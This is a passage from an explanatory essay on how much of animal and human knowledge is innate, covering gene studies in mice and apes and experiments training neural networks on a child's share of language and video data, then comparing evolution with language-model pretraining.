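The human changes seem to have some effect. Giving mice the human version of the protein altered their learning and the connections between the cortex and the basal ganglia, deep structures that help animals learn sequences of movements. Sebastian Haesler and colleagues (2007) reduced the gene's activity in a part of the basal ganglia that young zebra finches use to learn songs. The finches still sang, but they copied their tutors inaccurately. *Accelerated FoxP2 Evolution in Echolocating Bats* (2007) found that the gene varies more in bats than in other groups of animals, which also suggests that its role is wider than speech.

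FOXP2 also doesn't seem to explain much of the ordinary variation in language ability. *Common Genetic Variants in FOXP2 Are Not Associated with Individual Differences* (2016) tested 13 common variants in 812 people and found no link, although a sample of that size could miss very small effects. Most researchers now see FOXP2 as one of many genes that help build circuits for learning and controlling skilled movements, including speech. The KE mutation shows that normal speech requires a working copy of the gene from each parent, but it is not evidence that the gene stores grammar.

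### Crossing mice that dig different burrows

A trait that varies little within a species is hard to trace to particular genes. One solution is to cross two closely related species that differ in the trait, so that their descendants vary widely in it.

Hopi Hoekstra's laboratory did this with two North American mouse species. Oldfield mice dig burrows about 40 centimetres long, with an entrance tunnel, a nest chamber and an escape tunnel that stops just below the surface. Deer mice dig an entrance tunnel of about 7 centimetres and no escape tunnel. *Behavioral genetics and genomics* (Hoekstra and Robinson, 2022) describes oldfield mice that dug their species' usual burrow even though they had never touched soil or seen another mouse dig. They can do this at 19 days old, before weaning, although their first burrows are smaller.

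Jesse Weber, Brant Peterson and Hoekstra (2013) crossed oldfield mice with deer mice. The hybrids dug long burrows with escape tunnels, as oldfield mice do. The researchers then crossed the hybrids with deer mice, which gave offspring with about a quarter of their DNA from oldfield mice. Some of these dug long burrows without an escape tunnel, and others dug short burrows with one. Burrow length and the escape tunnel can therefore be inherited separately.

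The researchers compared the offspring's DNA with their burrows and linked three regions of the genome to tunnel length and a fourth, on another chromosome, to the escape tunnel. The three regions explained about 15% of the variation in length. Hoekstra and Robinson estimate that genes explain about 24% in total, so these regions account for more than half of the genetic effect. Much of the variation is not genetic, partly because the same mouse doesn't dig an identical burrow every time. Later work on gene activity in the mice's brains suggests that other regions have smaller effects.

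This is the clearest evidence that changes in a few regions of DNA can alter an innate behaviour. But the regions do not contain full instructions for a burrow, since both species already know how to dig. Hoekstra and Robinson suggest that the changes might affect a mouse's movements, for example, or how strongly it wants to dig. Each region also contains many genes, and most genes have several functions, so they doubt that any gene only affects burrowing.

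Some differences between wild populations are not genetic. Island and mainland deer mice differ in aggressiveness, but the difference disappeared in offspring raised in the same laboratory.

### What separates humans from chimpanzees

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. The often-quoted figure of about 1% for the genetic difference comes from the first chimpanzee genome, published in 2005, and counts only single-base differences in DNA that is easy to match between the two species.

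Yoo and colleagues produced nearly complete genomes for six other ape species. Between 12.5% and 27.3% of the genome did not match up one-to-one, depending on which species they compared. Much of this was repetitive DNA, which changes quickly and is hard to align, so these figures don't measure how different the animals are. Some of the differences found by comparing one genome from each species can also vary within a species, so *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes* (2025) aligned eight human genomes with 12 from other apes to separate differences between species from differences between individuals.

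Either percentage is large enough to allow a lot of new innate content. At the theoretical maximum of 600 bits per generation, and assuming 25 years per generation, selection could have added about 18 MB of information to the human genome since the split. The true amount is probably far smaller, but even one megabyte could hold thousands of simple templates like the 50-byte face.

The evidence on known genes points more towards growth and learning. Yoo and colleagues list several genes found only in humans, including NOTCH2NL and SRGAP2C, that researchers have linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex. In laboratory experiments, NOTCH2NL makes stem cells turn into neurons later, which can increase the number of neurons. When Ewoud Schmidt, Franck Polleux and colleagues (2021) gave mice SRGAP2C, neurons in the mice's cortex received more connections from other parts of the cortex, and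 the mice became better at learning to tell things apart by touch.

Much of the genetic difference in mental ability seems most likely to come from changes in how the brain grows and learns. This is an inference from one-sided evidence, because it is much easier to count extra neurons in a dish than to find a gene that makes a baby slightly more interested in voices or in what other people are looking at. The burrowing mice show that a few genetic changes can also add something quite specific, at least when most of the necessary behaviour already exists.

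A human upbringing is not enough for a chimpanzee to learn a full language. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes brought up a chimpanzee called Viki in their home and spent years teaching her to speak, but she learned only about four words. Her limited vocal control was part of the problem. Other chimpanzees have learned far more signs than Viki learned words, but none has acquired a full language, whereas children do from the same kind of experience. That could reflect a weaker ability to learn, less interest in communicating, or both.

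The comparison with chimpanzees is also weak evidence of how much innate content humans have in total, because a list of differences leaves out anything both species inherited from their common ancestor, however important. If primates have an innate face detector, humans and chimpanzees probably both inherited it, since infant monkeys also look at faces.

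## Artificial networks trained on a child's share of data

Children learn a language from experience that is not enough for a chimpanzee, perhaps because they are born with knowledge of language or because they are better at learning. Researchers can investigate this by training an artificial network on a child's experience, because they know exactly what the network started with.

If a network with few built-in assumptions learns a skill from what a child sees or hears, the skill need not be innate, though it could still be innate in children. For example, a network could probably learn to detect faces from a few weeks of what a baby sees, but babies prefer face-like patterns within minutes of birth. If the network fails, that shows only that this network lacked something. It could have lacked innate knowledge, but it could also have lacked a better memory, a body, or a kind of input that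 the researchers left out.

Every network starts with some built-in structure, and networks tested without any training respond selectively to some things because of it. Researchers choose a network's architecture (how its units connect), its objective (what its training rewards) and its data, and each choice can help it reach the right answer.

### Why grammar might be impossible to learn from examples

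In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children cannot learn grammar from examples alone. This is known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. The sentences a child hears are limited in number, sometimes garbled, and consistent with many possible sets of rules, yet children reliably arrive at the same rules as the people around them. A general-purpose learner would have no dependable way to pick out these rules, so Chomsky concluded that children must have innate biases, specific to language, that exclude the wrong ones.

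The standard example is the English yes-or-no question. "The boy can read" becomes "Can the boy read?" A child might conclude that the first auxiliary verb (a word such as "can", "has" or "did") moves to the front. Or the child might conclude that the auxiliary of the main clause does. For almost every question a child hears, both rules give the same result. They differ for a sentence with a relative clause near its start:

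The boy who has talked can read.

The first rule produces "Has the boy who talked can read?" and the second produces "Can the boy who has talked read?" To use the second rule, a child has to treat "the boy who has talked" as a single unit, whatever its length. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama found that children between three and five made many mistakes with such questions but usually chose the right auxiliary. For example, a child might put the right auxiliary at the front but then repeat it in its old place.

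Children seldom hear sentences that would settle the matter. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, by Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that such sentences make up less than 0.1% of the sentences people say to children. At five words per sentence, a typical length in speech to children, ten million words would contain fewer than 2,000 of them. Those few might still teach a child that words form units, and other kinds of sentence might too.

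### Networks that hear what children hear

Yang and colleagues cite three estimates of how many words a child has heard by the age of five: 15–55 million, 10–35 million and 6–60 million. The lowest figure is about 3,300 words a day and the highest about 33,000. Large language models usually need at least a thousand times as many words, so their fluency is little evidence of whether a child's share would be enough to learn a language.

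In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict the next word, using 9.6 million words that adults had said to or around American and Canadian children. They used two designs, neither of which has built-in rules about phrases or clauses. The LSTM reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. The transformer, the design behind current chatbots, can draw directly on any earlier word.

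The networks learned many simpler points of grammar well. Yedetore and colleagues then gave them six versions of each question with a relative clause and checked which version they assigned the highest probability. The correct version was the second-rarest choice. The chosen version was consistent with a rule based on clauses alone only about a quarter of the time.

In a second experiment, the networks were trained to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 pairs from the recordings. They nearly always produced the right first word for ordinary questions. For sentences where the two rules give different questions, they moved the first auxiliary to the front more often than the correct one. With some pairs of auxiliaries, they moved the same word to the front wherever it stood in the statement.

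Yedetore and colleagues think this supports an innate bias towards grammatical units, but they acknowledge that another general-purpose learner might have succeeded. Their networks were also trained only on written words, without the rhythm of speech, its meaning or any visual input. However, the text was already divided into words, which made the task easier than it is for children, who have to work out where one word ends and the next begins. The amount of data was near the low end of what a three-year-old has heard.

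Yang and colleagues tested larger amounts of data and three more rules that linguists often use in the argument. The first forbids questions such as "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" The second concerns which person "himself" or "herself" can refer to. The third allows "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?" The training text combined conversation, film subtitles, stories and simple encyclopedia articles. From training sets of up to 50 million words, Yang and colleagues removed every sentence they counted as direct evidence for the rules.

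The table shows how often each model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair than to the ungrammatical one. Guessing would give 50%. The last column is for a much simpler model that predicts each word from the four before it.

| Rule | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 50 million | Transformer, 100 million | Four-word model, 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
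| Yes-or-no questions | 56% | 54% | 52% | 61% |
| Forbidden "who" and "what" questions | 68% | 72% | 82% | 58% |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 53% | 65% | 73% | 45% |
| "Wanna" | 78% | 85% | 92% | 77% |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the transformer beat chance on all four rules after only ten million words. But the four-word model, which cannot represent a long clause, did better on yes-or-no questions, so a score slightly above 50% can come from clues in short runs of words. The results in the second and third rows are more convincing, because there the transformer clearly outperformed the four-word model and improved with more data.

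Putting the direct evidence back had no consistent effect, so what the networks learned must have come mostly from other sentences. Yes-or-no questions were still the exception, and the networks did not improve on them even at 100 million words. The same type of transformer scored 79% on them after training on 40 gigabytes of text, which suggests the design can learn something about the rule but needs far more text than a child gets.

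Yang and colleagues also tried building three kinds of help into networks trained on ten million words. They trained one network on nested brackets before it saw any English. In another, they encouraged the links between words to follow each sentence's grammatical structure. A third began with a short memory that gradually lengthened, as a young child's does. All three improved the networks' grammar in general, but none helped consistently with the four disputed rules. If children have an innate advantage with these rules, it is not simply one of these three kinds of help.

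### The BabyLM challenges

Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train the best language model they can on a limited number of words. One track allows 100 million, roughly the most a child needs, and the other allows 10 million. The first round drew more than 30 entries, as Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*.

One of the main tests, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), the best scores among the models reviewed are 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90%, and the majority verdict of a group of adults is right 96% of the time. The best models are not far behind people on common points of grammar, and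 ten times more training data raised the best score by only five percentage points.

Both scores belong to GPT-BERT, which won in 2024. Ordinary chatbots learn by predicting the next word. GPT-BERT also learns by filling in hidden words, using the words on both sides of the gap. Bazin and colleagues found that models trained to fill gaps generally did better on BLiMP than those that only predict the next word. In *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), which had 18 teams, the top two models also used the words on both sides. Children hear words in order, although they can go back over a sentence in memory.

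*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 winners mostly changed the training objective or the architecture. Separate prizes were given for performance on language tasks and for matching human behaviour, such as which words people take longer to read. On language tasks, the 100-million-word winner was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text after much of it has been hidden. The 10-million-word winner's training concentrated on hiding words that the model predicted poorly. Among the winners for matching human behaviour, one had several specialised sub-networks and another had extra training in following instructions.

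Many teams tried to copy how children learn by presenting easy sentences first, but this has not brought consistent gains. The year's progress was modest. On language tasks, the diffusion model scored 58.4, while the best version of GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained for comparison, scored 63.0. The winner of the 10-million-word track beat GPT-BERT by one point.

These models have several advantages over children. They usually go through their data repeatedly, and until 2025 there was no limit on how often. The limit is now ten passes through the full allowance, or a billion words in the larger track. Some of their text may also be cleaner and more informative than anything a toddler hears. Only about a tenth of the training data for GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, was speech directed at children. A third came from educational web pages and another third from Cosmopedia, a collection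 of texts written by a much larger language model.

It is unclear whether realistic data would help or hurt. Bazin and colleagues review an experiment in which networks trained on 4.3 million words from conversations with children did no better or worse on BLiMP than networks trained on Wikipedia. Yang and colleagues, however, found that their child-oriented mixture helped on three of the four disputed rules. Pictures have not helped so far. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the announcement of the fourth challenge, reports that no entry trained on both pictures and text had beaten the organisers' own models. Blind children learn to talk, so pictures cannot be essential, but these children can still link words to what they touch and do.

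After the first BabyLM challenge, its organisers concluded that a child-sized amount of text is enough for networks to learn robust generalisations about language, though not yet in the way people learn them (Wilcox, 2025). Bazin and colleagues conclude that BabyLM neither refutes nor proves the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. The results have considerably weakened the argument as it applies to common grammar, but networks trained on a child's share of text still do much worse than children on the rare constructions central to it.

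### Giving a network a prior

Another approach is to give a network helpful assumptions before it sees any language. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) starts from a Bayesian model, which weighs possible rules by how likely they are in advance and how well they fit the examples. Its prior, the set of probabilities assigned in advance, favours simple rules. Bayesian models can learn from very few examples but are hard to apply to real speech.

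To pass this prior to an LSTM, McCoy and Griffiths generated many artificial languages from the prior. One language might consist of any number of a's followed by the same number of b's. In each round, the researchers trained a copy of the network on examples from one language and tested it on new examples from that language. They then adjusted the original network's starting connections so that the next copy would learn better. After 25,000 rounds, they chose the starting connections that worked best on a separate set of languages.

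After this preparation, the network learned new artificial languages from few examples about as well as a Bayesian model did, and far better than an ordinary network. When it later trained on English, it handled phrases nested inside one another better than an ordinary network did. It also showed more priming, the tendency to assign a higher probability to a sentence structure just after processing a similar one.

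In a *Comment* on McCoy and Griffiths's paper, Well and colleagues (2026) argue that the network never acquired a Bayesian prior, because a true prior keeps influencing the learner throughout training, whereas McCoy and Griffiths changed only the starting point. Their networks then trained on each artificial language for just 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues let the training continue, the networks fitted the examples more closely but became worse at predicting new strings.

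The original test also considered only the 25 most common strings in a language, many of which the network had already seen. For the language of a's and b's, a network trained on 1,000 examples scored perfectly on that test. But it correctly predicted where a string should end only for strings with up to 38 a's, while the Bayesian model had learned the rule and could apply it to any number of a's.

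The same experiment also gives evidence of how useful the starting point was. After ten examples, none with more than four a's, the network counted correctly up to 51. It cannot have learned that from the examples alone. If a prior is anything that makes a learner favour some conclusions before seeing the data, this network had one, even if it was not Bayesian. But the benefit wore off, which is a more serious problem for the comparison with children, because an innate bias towards certain grammars would have to last through years of listening.

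### Seeing through a baby's camera

Researchers can record roughly what a baby sees by attaching a small camera to its head. The best-known collection, SAYCam, follows three children from 6 to 32 months of age, for about two hours a week. It contains 472 hours of video, including 194 from a child known as S. The newer BabyView collection has more than 860 hours. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), which compares models trained on such video, describes BabyView as the largest collection of its kind.

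Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake (2024) trained networks on about 200 hours of S's video without labels. On average, their best networks did about 70% as well on visual tasks as a strong network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks had general designs for processing images and no built-in list of objects. However, learning without labels needs an objective, such as producing similar responses to different croppings of the same picture. This objective builds in the assumption that an object stays the same when its position or size in the picture changes.

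Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of S's recordings to study how a child could learn what words refer to. One part of their network processed the video frames, and another processed what people were saying at the time. They trained the network to produce similar internal codes for frames and words that occurred together, and different codes for those that did not. They then tested it by giving it a word such as "ball" and having it choose the matching picture from four.

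The network was correct about 62% of the time on 22 words, compared with 25% for guessing. The recordings covered only around 1% of the child's waking hours. A child could therefore link many early words to objects by noticing what occurs together, without innate knowledge of what words are likely to mean. The network had some help, because people had written out the speech as separate words. But unlike a child, it could not ask questions, point, or follow a parent's gaze.

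The success also depended partly on S's surroundings. The test frames came from the same child's camera, so they showed familiar toys and rooms. Accuracy fell to about 35% on photographs of unfamiliar objects against a plain background. Other studies often have the same limitation. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) describes a commonly used test set of 58,000 labelled frames in 26 categories, all from S. *EgoBabyVLM* notes that it is still uncertain how robust and general this kind of word learning is.

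Models trained on head-camera video cannot show whether newborns have a face detector. The SAYCam recordings start at six months and the BabyView recordings at about five, by which time babies have seen faces for hundreds of hours and parts of their cortex already respond selectively to faces. A model of the newborn's preference would need to start with what the baby sees in the first minutes after birth.

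### Surprise at impossible events

Babies often look longer at events that should be impossible, which is part of the evidence for core knowledge. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test of a network called V-JEPA. Yann LeCun, Marcus's opponent in the 2017 debate about innateness, was one of the researchers.

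V-JEPA learns by predicting hidden parts of a video. It predicts an internal code for the hidden part rather than the exact colour of each point, and this code can leave out unpredictable details such as the flicker of leaves. Garrido and colleagues measured surprise by comparing the network's prediction of what would come next with the code for what actually did. They showed the network pairs of nearly identical videos, one possible and one impossible. It passed if the impossible one produced the larger error.

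Their main model was right for 98% of the pairs in the IntPhys tests, but for only 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel. The next table shows results for a somewhat smaller version, trained on 15 years' worth of online tutorial videos.

| What the impossible video violates | Test set | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects continue to exist when hidden | IntPhys | 86% | 51% |
| Objects move along continuous paths | IntPhys | 86% | 51% |
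| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 84% | 52% |
| Objects fall without support | GRASP | 98% | 58% |
| Gravity | GRASP | 75% | 55% |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62% | 54% |
| Colour, solidity and collisions | GRASP | No reliable gain | – |
| Gravity and solidity | InfLevel | No reliable gain | – |

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network does not need built-in core knowledge to develop an understanding of physics. The results support this for hidden objects, at least in short clips. But the network failed on solidity, and some babies seem to expect objects to be solid by three and a half months. The network's memory covers only three or four seconds, and collisions may be rare in its training videos, so its failure doesn't show that solidity can't be learned.

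The network needed surprisingly little varied video. Trained on only 128 hours of tutorials, about as long as a baby is awake in two weeks, it scored above 70% on each of the three IntPhys properties. But Garrido and colleagues kept the total amount of training the same, equivalent to watching 30 years of video, so the network went through each hour about 2,000 times. People making tutorials also choose what to film and keep the important objects in view, unlike a baby wearing a camera.

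In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on SAYCam instead and used a newer set of tests with more realistic lighting and moving cameras. The model scored 50%, the same as guessing, while people scored 96%. A version trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored only 54%, and a larger one trained on more than a million hours scored 52%, so the baby's view was not the main problem. The earlier successes may have depended on simpler scenes, and Su and colleagues suggest that a learner may need to act on objects as well as watch them.

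### A more successful learner, with more built in

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, got much better results from head-camera video by changing the training objective. Their network is given one complete frame and a tenth of another, taken a fraction of a second later, and is trained to fill in the rest. The first frame shows what things look like, so the visible patches of the later one mainly show how things have moved. The training therefore separates appearance from movement without labels for either.

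The researchers then get answers from the network by changing its input and looking at what it predicts. To find the edges of a cup, for example, they shift one small patch of the cup in the input and count whatever the network predicts will move with that patch as part of the cup.

After training on 868 hours of BabyView video from 34 children, about three months of waking life, the network rivalled many systems trained with human labels at finding objects and tracking movement. Given a pair of images like those from two eyes, it correctly judged which of two points was further away over 90% of the time. On short tests of how objects move when a hand pushes or lifts them, it scored close to 100% in nearly every category. A version of V-JEPA trained on the same videos did much worse.

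It also performed about as well on most tasks with just 132 hours from one child. The result held when the network went through that child's videos only once, in the order the child had experienced them, which is closer to childhood experience than thousands of repeats. However, the physical tests did not include hidden objects, because the network compares only two frames and has no memory beyond them.

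Aw and colleagues would count the architecture, the way of learning, and the small programs that query the network as innate. They suggest that evolution could have supplied these programs as brain circuits, since they are compact enough to fit through the genomic bottleneck. Everything about particular objects comes from experience. Performance fell substantially when the researchers instead hid equal amounts of both frames during training, so the built-in choices mattered.

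The program for finding objects also contains the assumption that parts which move together belong to the same thing. Four-month-olds seem to rely on the same principle when they see a half-hidden moving rod as one object. The experiment is therefore good evidence that babies do not need innate knowledge of cups or toys, but weaker evidence against the more abstract core knowledge that Spelke proposes.

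### Simulated chicks

Newly hatched chicks allow a more exact comparison with artificial networks than human babies do, because researchers can control everything a chick sees but can record only a small part of what a baby has seen. Justin Wood and colleagues raise chicks in chambers where the only object is an animation on a screen. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reviews experiments in which chicks that had seen a single object from a limited range of angles could recognise it from new angles. Chicks raised this way can also pick an object out from its background and keep track of it when it is hidden.

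Image-recognition networks usually train on thousands of different objects. Donsuk Lee, Pranav Gujarathi and Wood (2021) tested whether they could learn as much as the chicks had from just one. They built a virtual copy of the chamber in a video-game engine, moved a virtual chick around it, recorded what it would have seen and trained networks on those images. The networks learned to recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks had. In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood got a similar result with transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images.

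The earlier networks repeated the same small filters across the whole image. The transformers did not, but they were trained to respond similarly to images seen close together in time. That works because an object in view usually stays there for a moment, so a learner can connect different views of it without a label. The brain could follow such a rule too, since synapses strengthen according to which neurons fire and when.

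One object can therefore provide a lot of data if the learner sees it from many positions. This weakens the argument that chicks must have innate knowledge of objects because they learn from so little data. But the researchers had to train a simple classifier to read the answer from the networks' responses, while a chick acts on what it sees without this training. The researchers also controlled the virtual chick's movements, whereas a real chick decides where to go, and its innate tendency to approach and follow certain things affects what it learns about.

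The same method could test face detection. Chicks that have never seen a face still approach a face-like pattern, so researchers could train networks on everything such chicks had seen and check whether the networks also prefer the pattern. If networks of many designs showed no preference, general visual learning would be unlikely to explain the chicks' preference. If the networks did prefer the pattern, researchers could look for the feature of their design or training that produced the preference.

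## Comparing people with artificial learning systems

Some researchers train a network on only what one child sees or hears, but companies train their language models on far more. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, learned from 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which is roughly 27 trillion words. A person reading all day, every day, would need about 300,000 years to read that much. Children learn to talk in a few years. One popular explanation is that evolution gave them a head start by "pretraining" the human brain.

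During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. It stores what it learns in its weights, the strengths of its connections. Developers then train it further, for example through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Once people start using the model, its weights usually stay fixed, but it can still pick up a new task from the instructions and examples in its prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning.

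### What in a model corresponds to the genome?

The comparison depends on whether evolution's contribution corresponds to a learning system's pretrained weights or to the program that researchers write before training starts.

| | Evolution supplies something like pretrained weights | Evolution supplies something like the training program |
|---|---|---|
| What a baby inherits | Knowledge and skills | An architecture, a learning rule, starting values and a reward |
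| What a newborn resembles | A pretrained model | An untrained network |
| What childhood resembles | Further training and in-context learning | The whole of training |

In size, the human genome falls between the code that trains a language model and the weights of the trained model. nanoGPT, a minimal training program by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has about 600 lines, or roughly 30 kilobytes. The conserved part of the human genome could hold up to 83 megabytes, nearly 3,000 times as much. Kimi K2, a Chinese language model from 2025, has a trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up a terabyte, about 12,000 times the capacity of the conserved DNA and 1,300 times that of the entire genome.

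These comparisons are rough because nanoGPT relies on large software libraries, much as a genome relies on a living cell. But they suggest a baby could inherit much more than a learning algorithm, including many simple detectors and drives. It could not inherit nearly as many facts as a language model stores.

### Is evolution a kind of pretraining?

One argument for comparing evolution to pretraining is that a great deal of experience has shaped the genome. Zador describes evolution as a sort of reinforcement learning in which the reward is the number of offspring. Evolution has drawn on the lives of quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years. Selection can also make some things easier to learn than others. The monkeys that learned from a videotape to fear snakes, for example, did not learn to fear flowers the same way. Similarly, a pretrained model learns many new tasks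 faster than an untrained one.

Karpathy accepts part of the analogy. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he points out that a zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, which it cannot have learned by trial and error. AI developers have no practical way to rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate documents from the internet. Karpathy calls this training "crappy evolution", a workable way to reach a starting point from which reinforcement learning can succeed.

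Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, objected that evolution mostly provides an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, while pretraining provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining does both. A model picks up facts, but it also develops general circuits for recognising and continuing patterns, which let it learn from its prompt. He suspects that the facts hold models back by encouraging them to rely on memory, and would like to remove most of the facts and keep a "cognitive core". That core would be closer to what a genome provides.

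Evolution also passes on very little of what animals experience. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, notes that the animals of one generation together perform many billions of learning steps, and that the results are lost when they die. Pretraining, by contrast, keeps adjusting the same weights from start to finish. The theoretical maximum that selection can add in humans is 600 bits per generation, about the information in a hundred words of English. The quadrillions of lives are therefore weak evidence of how much a baby inherits.

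Zador thinks the genome's limited capacity may have advantages. Engineers who reuse a trained network for a new task usually copy most or all of its weights, including details that suit only the old task. A genome can pass on only compact rules, which are more likely to work in new situations. The simulated cheetahs that adapted faster to stronger gravity after compression support this idea. Zador also notes that the lungfish has a far larger genome, so the size of ours could be an advantage rather than a constraint. This argument is less convincing because much of the lungfish's extra DNA is repetitive, so it does not show that selection could have stored more useful information in the human genome.

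Marcus objects to calling evolution a form of learning. He argues that if "learning" covers any change over time, rock formations have learned too. Evolution is one way of building prior knowledge into an animal, so calling it learning does not show that animals lack such knowledge.

Ilya Sutskever, another founder of OpenAI, sees no exact human counterpart to pretraining. In Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), he says that pretraining is an attempt to supply what people get from both evolution and childhood. Culture complicates the comparison further. In slides for a talk, Zador suggests that people learn no better than other animals but have better priors, which they get from one another. A language model gets much of the same material from books and websites. People, however, acquire culture through years of listening, watching and schooling, so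 it counts as part of what they learn during their lives.

The analogy is therefore reasonable if it means only that both processes make later learning faster. It does not explain how people can know so much after reading so little, because newborns do not inherit the knowledge found in books.

### Counting the data

A child hears between 6 and 60 million words by the age of five. At the same daily rate, the total reaches 24–240 million by the age of 20. Reading for an hour a day from the age of eight would add about 65 million, too few to change the comparison with large models much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not usually publish how much text their models train on, so this comparison uses the disclosed figure for Qwen3, a large model trained on 36 trillion tokens. The strongest models of late 2026 may well have used more.

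Yann LeCun argues that counting words is misleading because children learn mostly from their senses. Kristin Koch and colleagues (2006) recorded from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. Two eyes would send 2.5 megabytes per second. LeCun estimates that a child is awake for 16,000 hours in the first four years, and in that time the eyes would send about 144 terabytes. Qwen3's training text is about the same size, at roughly four bytes per token.

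| What is counted | Person | Model | Model's data divided by person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words heard by age 5 | 6–60 million | 27 trillion | 450,000–4.5 million |
| Words heard by age 20 | 24–240 million | 27 trillion | 110,000–1.1 million |
| Signals from the eyes by age 4 | 144 terabytes | 144 terabytes | 1 |
| Signals from the eyes by age 20 | About 1,000 terabytes | 144 terabytes | 0.14 |
| Information used in thought and action by age 20 | 0.5 gigabytes | 18 terabytes | About 36,000 |

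The last row uses an estimate by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025), who reviewed activities from typing to playing video games and concluded that human thought and behaviour handle only about 10 bits per second. The model's figure is based on the assumption that English carries about one bit of information per letter. The two figures are not quite alike, because the human figure measures the information people use and the model's figure measures the information the text contains.

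The model gets a million times as much data as a person or a seventh as much, depending on what is counted. No single ratio is right for every purpose. Much of what the eyes send is repetitive, because one moment looks much like the next and both eyes see nearly the same thing. Text is a summary that people have already made of what matters to them. Children born blind learn to talk, so visual data cannot be the main reason children need so few words.

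Including the genome hardly changes the totals, because it holds at most 775 MB, equal to about five minutes of signals from the eyes. But information that selection has kept for millions of years could be much more useful than the same amount of visual data. Sutskever similarly suggests that evolution gave people a small amount of the most useful information possible.

### How much of the brain starts out blank?

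Zador explains the difference in data by arguing that animals learn less than AI researchers assume. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a rival starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. If both end up equally capable, the first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive and they can breed sooner.

Zador adds in his slides that animals often learn poorly in the laboratory. Trainers have to build a task up in small steps from what the animal already does, whereas a reinforcement-learning program can start with random moves. This is good evidence that animals lack powerful general-purpose learning algorithms, but it is weaker evidence about people, who can learn a new card game from a few sentences.

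Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, proposes in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (last revised in January 2026) that more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, starts with no useful content and learns from scratch. Byrnes calls this part the learning subsystem. The brainstem and some other old structures do not learn from scratch, and Byrnes calls them the steering subsystem because they supply the innate reactions and rewards that guide learning.

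Byrnes's and Zador's views are partly compatible. A system that learns from scratch can still have an architecture that makes some things much easier to learn, and Zador counts the rules that produce such an architecture as innate. Byrnes and Zador differ over how much the cortex can do before it has learned anything. Byrnes's view that the cortex learns from scratch fits the random-looking connections in the memory circuit of young mice, and the ferrets that learned to see with auditory cortex. It fits less easily with newborn monkeys, whose visual cortex already has maps and cells that respond most to lines at particular angles. Waves of spontaneous activity may have trained some of these circuits before birth, which would be consistent with Byrnes's view if learning from signals the body generates itself counts as learning.

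The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone thinks that the cortex learns, but that the brain also has a large innate contribution. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he has argued since 2016 that evolution built many specialised cost functions into the brain. A cost function is a formula that scores how badly a learner is doing and so determines what it learns. AI developers tend to use simple ones, such as the error in predicting the next token. In Patel's *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), Marblestone suggests that different parts of the brain have different cost functions, which switch on at different ages.

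Patel saw that this could explain how such a small genome has such large effects. The genome may not need to store an animal's knowledge if it can specify what the animal should find rewarding. A reward can take a single line of code, and a thousand such lines would take up perhaps 50 kilobytes.

Marblestone's main evidence comes from catalogues of cell types in the mouse brain, which list many more kinds of specialised cells in the older regions below the cortex than in the cortex itself. Cells that differ in their surface molecules can connect to particular partners without experience, so the greater variety fits the idea that the older regions contain many innate circuits. But the catalogues do not show what the circuits do, and Marblestone acknowledges that nobody knows how most of these cells connect.

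Face recognition would fit this account well if a crude subcortical detector made faces rewarding to look at and the cortex learned the rest. Marblestone says the superior colliculus has an innate ability to detect faces, but the recordings of face responses there come from adult monkeys.

### Can a genome specify what people care about?

An innate reward for sweet tastes is easy to imagine, because the tongue has receptors for sugar. It is much harder to see how a genome could make people care about their reputation, because a child has to learn what a reputation is, and the neurons that come to represent it may be in different places in different people.

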